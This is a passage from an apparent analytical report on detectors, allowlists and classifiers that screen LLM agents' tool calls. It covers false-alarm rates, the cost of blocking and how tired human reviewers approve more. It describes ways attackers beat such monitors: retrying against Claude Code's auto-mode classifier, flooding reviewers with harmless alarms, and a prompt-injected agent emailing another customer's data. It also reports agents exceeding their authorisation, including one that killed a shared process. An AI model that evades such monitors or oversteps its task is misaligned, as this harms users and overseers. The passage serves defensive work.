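If a test of *n* independent benign runs produces no false alarms, we can be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* runs is (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*.

Suppose a detector catches every attack and one run in 1,000 is an attack.

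| Benign runs without a false alarm | False-positive rate could be as high as | Precision could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 91% |

The full-text detector raised no alarms in 825 benign runs, which puts an upper limit of 0.36% on its false-alarm rate. (The study's own limit is slightly higher because it uses a stricter interval.) The test was therefore too small to show that most of the detector's alarms would be real at an attack rate of 0.1%, even on data from the same generator.

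Any false alarms raise the number of runs required. The limit is about 4.7/*n* after one false alarm and about 6.3/*n* after two. Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. Most importantly, the limit applies only to runs like those in the test. The full-text detector also raised no false alarms on the 392 benign AgentDojo runs, though it was useless there.

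### Snowflake's internal reviews

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published some results from real use, though only in its own accounts. Its detector uses AI models rather than an allowlist to assess, from the order of an agent's actions, whether a session involves dangerous activity, mainly computer misuse by the person directing the agent. Reviewers examined 610 sessions the detector had flagged.

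| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Possible | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flagged sessions were confirmed as dangerous, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 5%. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were dangerous, the figure would be 8%. Most of the others were legitimate work that looked risky, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting.

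Snowflake says the figures don't represent accuracy in production. The detector had selected the sessions, and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The account omits the total number of sessions the detector screened, so nobody can calculate the false-positive rate or the base rate from it.

A separate account from Snowflake is more favourable. In a trial on about 12,000 agent runs by engineering staff, a two-stage version of the detector flagged three people. One case was real, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two people were developing software in a way that resembled network scanning. Three reasoning models also reviewed every run, flagged or not, and human reviewers examined the runs where the models disagreed.

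The company counted people instead of runs, but if each of the two innocent people had one flagged run, the false-positive rate was about 0.02%, far lower than in any of the allowlist tests. This may be because the detector's second stage considers a person's role and permissions. In another trial, with security testers, the detector first found risky activity for every participant but raised no alerts after considering their authorisation. The trial with engineers had only one confirmed case, which is too few to establish a detection rate.

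### How often attackers succeed against deployed agents

The trial with engineers also gives a rough base rate, which most studies of agents lack. One confirmed case in 12,000 runs is about 0.008%, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 470,000 to one in 2,200. But in that case the agent overstepped its task, and Snowflake reports no attacker. Its engineers may also use agents very differently from how a customer-service department would.

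Snowflake says its production system processes about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If one run in 12,000 were dangerous, there would be 1.5 such runs a day. If the detector caught them all and flagged 36 runs, about 4% of the alarms would be real. This rough estimate is close to the 3.4% in the review of flagged sessions, but that may be a coincidence, because the estimate depends on a single case.

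None of the studies discussed here measured how often attackers hijack agents in ordinary use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* describes successful hijacks as probably "a small and unknown share" of sessions. Zavrak used research benchmarks and hopes to test on logs of real attacks as they become available. The web search by Khodayari and colleagues measured how often pages contain injections, which is only part of the risk. The rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in the tables are therefore assumptions.

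An operator can get a local estimate by investigating every alarm for a while:

base rate ≈ confirmed attacks ÷ (detection rate × number of runs)

For example, if reviewers confirm 9 attacks in 300,000 runs and the list catches 90% of attacks, about one run in 30,000 is an attack. With so few confirmed cases, the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The 90% also has to be measured on planted attacks, so if real attackers use methods that the list misses, the estimated attack rate will be too low.

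## What a false alarm costs

If one run in 1,000 were an attack, the great majority of alarms from the published systems would be false. A learned allowlist may still be worth enforcing, because one theft can do more damage than interrupting many harmless tasks.

### When blocking pays

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that blocking prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping legitimate work if it is not. On average, blocking prevents harm of *p·H* and costs (1 − *p*)·*C*, so it pays when

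p·H > (1 − p)·C

At AgentGuardian's precision of 0.9%, there are about 110 false alarms for each true one (0.991 ÷ 0.009), so *H* must exceed about 110 times *C*.

| Share of alarms that are real | Blocking pays if H is more than |
|---|---|
| 46% | 1.2 × C |
| 8.3% | 11 × C |
| 4.3% | 22 × C |
| 0.9% | 110 × C |
| 0.09% | 1,110 × C |

*C* may be small, because an agent can often recover from a refusal. In Praetor's test, 12 blocked calls led to only 2 failed tasks. If retries do no harm, the average *C* is a sixth of the harm from a failed task. At a precision of 0.9%, blocking would then be worthwhile if an attack did more harm than about 18 failed tasks.

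*H* may also be smaller than the full damage of an attack. If half of the blocked attacks succeed by another route, blocking prevents only half the damage, and an attack has to be twice as harmful to justify blocking.

Any figure for *H* is a rough estimate. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the damage from a missed threat as unbounded, which, taken literally, would justify refusing every call. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats letting a dangerous action run as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and acknowledges that this ratio is a choice. At that ratio, blocking is the better option if more than about 2% of alarms are real.

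The chance that an alarm is real also varies between alarms. An email to a new address, sent just after the agent read a stranger's message, is more suspicious than a third `read_ticket` in a row. An operator who uses the list's overall precision to decide how to handle both will block too many reads or too few emails.

### Four responses to an unlisted call

| Response | If the alarm is real | If the alarm is false | As false alarms increase |
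|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call and let the agent try another way | The call fails, but the attacker may find another route | The agent retries, and some tasks fail | More tasks fail |
| Ask the user | The attack waits for an answer | The user loses a few seconds | Users approve out of habit |
| Pause the run for a specialist | The attack waits for a decision | The task waits too, and the specialist loses a minute or more | The queue outgrows the staff |
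| Log the call and let it through | The attack succeeds | The task continues | Nobody reads the log |

If alarms arrive faster than specialists can review them, paused runs pile up. Dang estimates that approving a new sequence takes 1.5 minutes. In the deployment with 10,000 runs and 10 attacks, a list with AgentGuardian's error rates would raise about 1,000 alarms a day, which would take 25 hours to review. Two specialists working eight hours each could clear 640 a day, so after five days more than 1,800 paused runs would be waiting. If the list flagged 2% of benign runs instead of 10%, it would raise 209 alarms a day, which one person could review in about five hours.

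Asking users to review the alarms spreads the work among them. The same 1,000 alarms come to one prompt for every ten runs, so someone who gives the agent one task a day would see a prompt about every ten days. A developer whose agent works all day might see dozens. The operator also has to be able to trust the user with the decision, which is a problem for a customer-service agent because its user is the customer, who may be the attacker.

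Logging suits actions that somebody can undo, such as an edit to a document with a saved history, much better than payments or emails.

### Refusing a call without ending the task

A system that refuses flagged calls without asking a human can tolerate many false alarms if the agent usually recovers from them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that depends on this recovery. In auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, an LLM classifier decides whether to allow risky actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier is not a learned allowlist, but it can also refuse harmless actions.

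The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval about 8% to 30%), and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

With a miss rate of 17%, about 17% of auto mode's alarms would be real if one call in 1,000 was dangerous, and about 2% if one in 10,000 was. Most of its alarms are therefore probably false, yet Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Blocking is worthwhile in the first case if the harm from a dangerous call (*H*) is more than about 5 times the harm from blocking a safe one (*C*), and in the second if it is more than about 48 times.

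Anthropic keeps *C* low by returning each refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once. If every false alarm ended the session instead, and errors were independent, a session with 100 checked calls would have a 33% chance of ending early.

A hijacked agent can retry too, so Claude Code returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt to leak data had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker would have a 16% chance of success with three attempts and a 69% chance with 20. These figures are probably too high, because a classifier that refuses one attempt is likely to refuse similar ones. A learned allowlist always returns the same result for the same call in the same state, so repeating the call doesn't help the attacker.

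The error rates also depend heavily on the test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of an outside test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). That test used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as instructions to clean up old files, and an LLM labelled the results with some human checking. It therefore doesn't show how auto mode performs in ordinary use, but its false-positive rate was 50 times Anthropic's 0.4%, which is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure elsewhere.

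### How carefully people approve requests

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If one in 1,000 prompts is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, so these figures don't prove that people are careless.

An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

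Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers were not risking their own projects, so real developers may be more careful. Tiredness from the coding itself may explain part of the decline, but an approval step that catches one dangerous command in twenty offers little protection, whatever the cause.

People also turn such checks off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The blocking rule doesn't account for the risk that false alarms lead people to disable the control.

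People did better in a study with few prompts and many bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who approved every action individually stopped about 60% of the seven, compared with about 54% for automated review.

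A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group stopped only about 40% of unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Letting users write the rules therefore doesn't remove the approval problem if they mostly choose "ask".

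Part of the gap between 60% and 13.6% may come from how often people saw something wrong. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites research suggesting that people become worse at spotting malicious emails as these become rarer. It also cites an experiment in which participants judged a new set of alarms more accurately if 52% of their training alarms had been real than if 12% had. A low base rate may therefore reduce the reviewer's detection rate as well as the list's precision.

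The same tendency may appear in ordinary work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared early and late reviews by people who check code from AI agents on open-source projects. The reviewers' approval rate for agent code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they put less effort into comments. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than growing trust in the agents, because submissions also waited longer for review, though trust could explain some of it.

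Turan models how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 alarms, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further alarm, down to a minimum of 20%. If an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones and the check flags 88% of harmless actions, the reviewer sees 44 alarms before the attack and has a 40% chance of approving it. If the check flags only 26%, the reviewer sees 13 alarms first and catches the attack. Nobody has fitted the assumed fatigue curve to real reviewers, but someone who can submit support tickets could plausibly flood an allowlist's reviewers with odd, harmless requests.

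### The four responses in dollars

The approval data allow a rough comparison of the responses. Suppose the list raises 9 real alarms and 999 false ones a day, and each attack does $1,000 of harm. A specialist costs $60 an hour and catches 80% of attacks. The table gives the daily cost of each response if wrongly refusing a call costs $2 (for example, because the agent usually recovers) or $20 (for example, because the company often loses a sale).

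| Response | Refusal costs $2 | Refusal costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Refuse | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Ask users who catch 13.6% of attacks | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Ask users who catch 60% of attacks | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Pause for a specialist | $3,300 | $3,300 |

These figures leave out users' time and the cost of delays, and assume that users and specialists never refuse legitimate calls. Refusing is the cheapest response when the agent recovers easily but the most expensive otherwise, so an operator should measure how often agents still finish their tasks after a refusal before choosing between automatic refusal and review.

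### Alarms in security centres

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, already deal with very low precision. A survey by Ndichu and colleagues cites one centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. It reports that analysts cope by suppressing whole types of alert, skimming for high severity ratings and relying too much on those ratings. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

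That figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
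| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, one of which caused 1,101 of them. The 0.01% figure counts only successful attacks as real. If failed attacks are included, more than a quarter of the alerts were real.

The centre automatically blocked the sources of 45% of the alerts, although about four in ten of these alerts had a harmless cause. That left a team of nine with about 13,764 alerts a day. Spending 1.5 minutes on each would take 344 hours a day, so the team can't have examined them all individually.

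Even so, the monitor detected 7 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. One of these attacks, unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, caused only one of that day's 24,921 alerts. That alert identified mining specifically, because the team had added a rule for it after an earlier incident. An alarm from a learned allowlist would be much harder to pick out because it doesn't identify a specific problem.

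Another attack shows the weakness of logging without blocking. The attacker broke into a database server at 03:42, and the first alert came two minutes later. An analyst cut off the server at 07:11, after it had spent more than three hours scanning other networks and guessing passwords. An analyst would have much less time to stop an agent from emailing stolen data, which can take only seconds.

Ranking alarms can reduce the time needed to review them. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that ranks alerts higher when, for example, one computer produces several different kinds within an hour. Across eight datasets, its mean AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. In the dataset where attacks were rarest, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real, and the top tenth of the ranking contained 43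 of them. At 1.5 minutes per alert, reviewing only that tenth would cut the work from 230 hours to 23 and raise precision from 0.5% to 4.7%.

Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, and Uetz and colleagues did not measure fatigue itself. The method uses alerts that arrive after the one it is ranking, so it may need to wait half an hour. When it used only earlier alerts, its mean AUROC fell to 0.75. It therefore suits sorting a log better than deciding whether to block a call. An attack that needs only one unlisted email may also leave no cluster of alarms to find.

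Ranking alerts by rarity alone did no better than chance on average, which is discouraging for allowlists because they flag calls for being unfamiliar. But the results varied widely across datasets. With a one-day window, the AUROC was 0.99 on the dataset with the rarest attacks, 0.40 on the one with the next rarest, and 0.02 on one where attacks caused 98% of the alerts.

### Different limits for different tools

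The harm from an attack and the cost of a refusal both depend on the tool. Rearranging the blocking rule gives the precision above which blocking pays:

p > C / (C + H)

The amounts in this table are invented, but they show how one list can suit some tools and not others.

| Unlisted call | Harm if it is an attack | Cost of wrongly refusing it | Blocking pays if more than this share of alarms is real |
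|---|---|---|---|
| Delete records that have no backup | $5,000 | $5 | 0.1% |
| Make a payment | $2,000 | $10 | 0.5% |
| Email a new address | $500 | $5 | 1% |
| Read an ordinary file | $5 | $1 | 17% |

If 0.9% of alarms were real for every tool, the gateway should refuse unlisted deletions and payments but let the agent read files. Emails fall just below the limit for refusal, so a slightly higher estimate of their harm would change the decision. Reading a file does little harm in this example because an attacker still needs another tool to send the contents out. Files containing salary records or passwords would justify a stricter limit.

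An operator can apply this to a learned allowlist by setting the pruning threshold separately for each tool. A payment route might need three recorded runs to be listed, while a file-reading route needs only one. The gateway can also refuse unlisted payments but only log unlisted reads. If a detector produces a score, the operator can set a lower alarm threshold for deletions than for reads.

Claude Code already checks some tools more strictly than others. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, partly because users can review the edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go through it. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still advises people to review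 the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Exempting tools from the classifier also leads to missed actions. In the outside test of auto mode, the published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, so a better classifier could not have caught them.

Letting unlisted reads through a sequence allowlist can also weaken its check on later calls. Suppose the support agent has read a ticket and written its summary, so the list permits `send_email` next. An injected instruction then makes the agent read another customer's file. If the gateway logs this read but leaves its pointer where it was, it will still permit the email, which may now contain the other customer's details. The gateway could let the read through and require approval for the next email or payment in that run. Most harmless reads would then need no human decision, because people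 would be asked only when the agent tried to send an email or make a payment.
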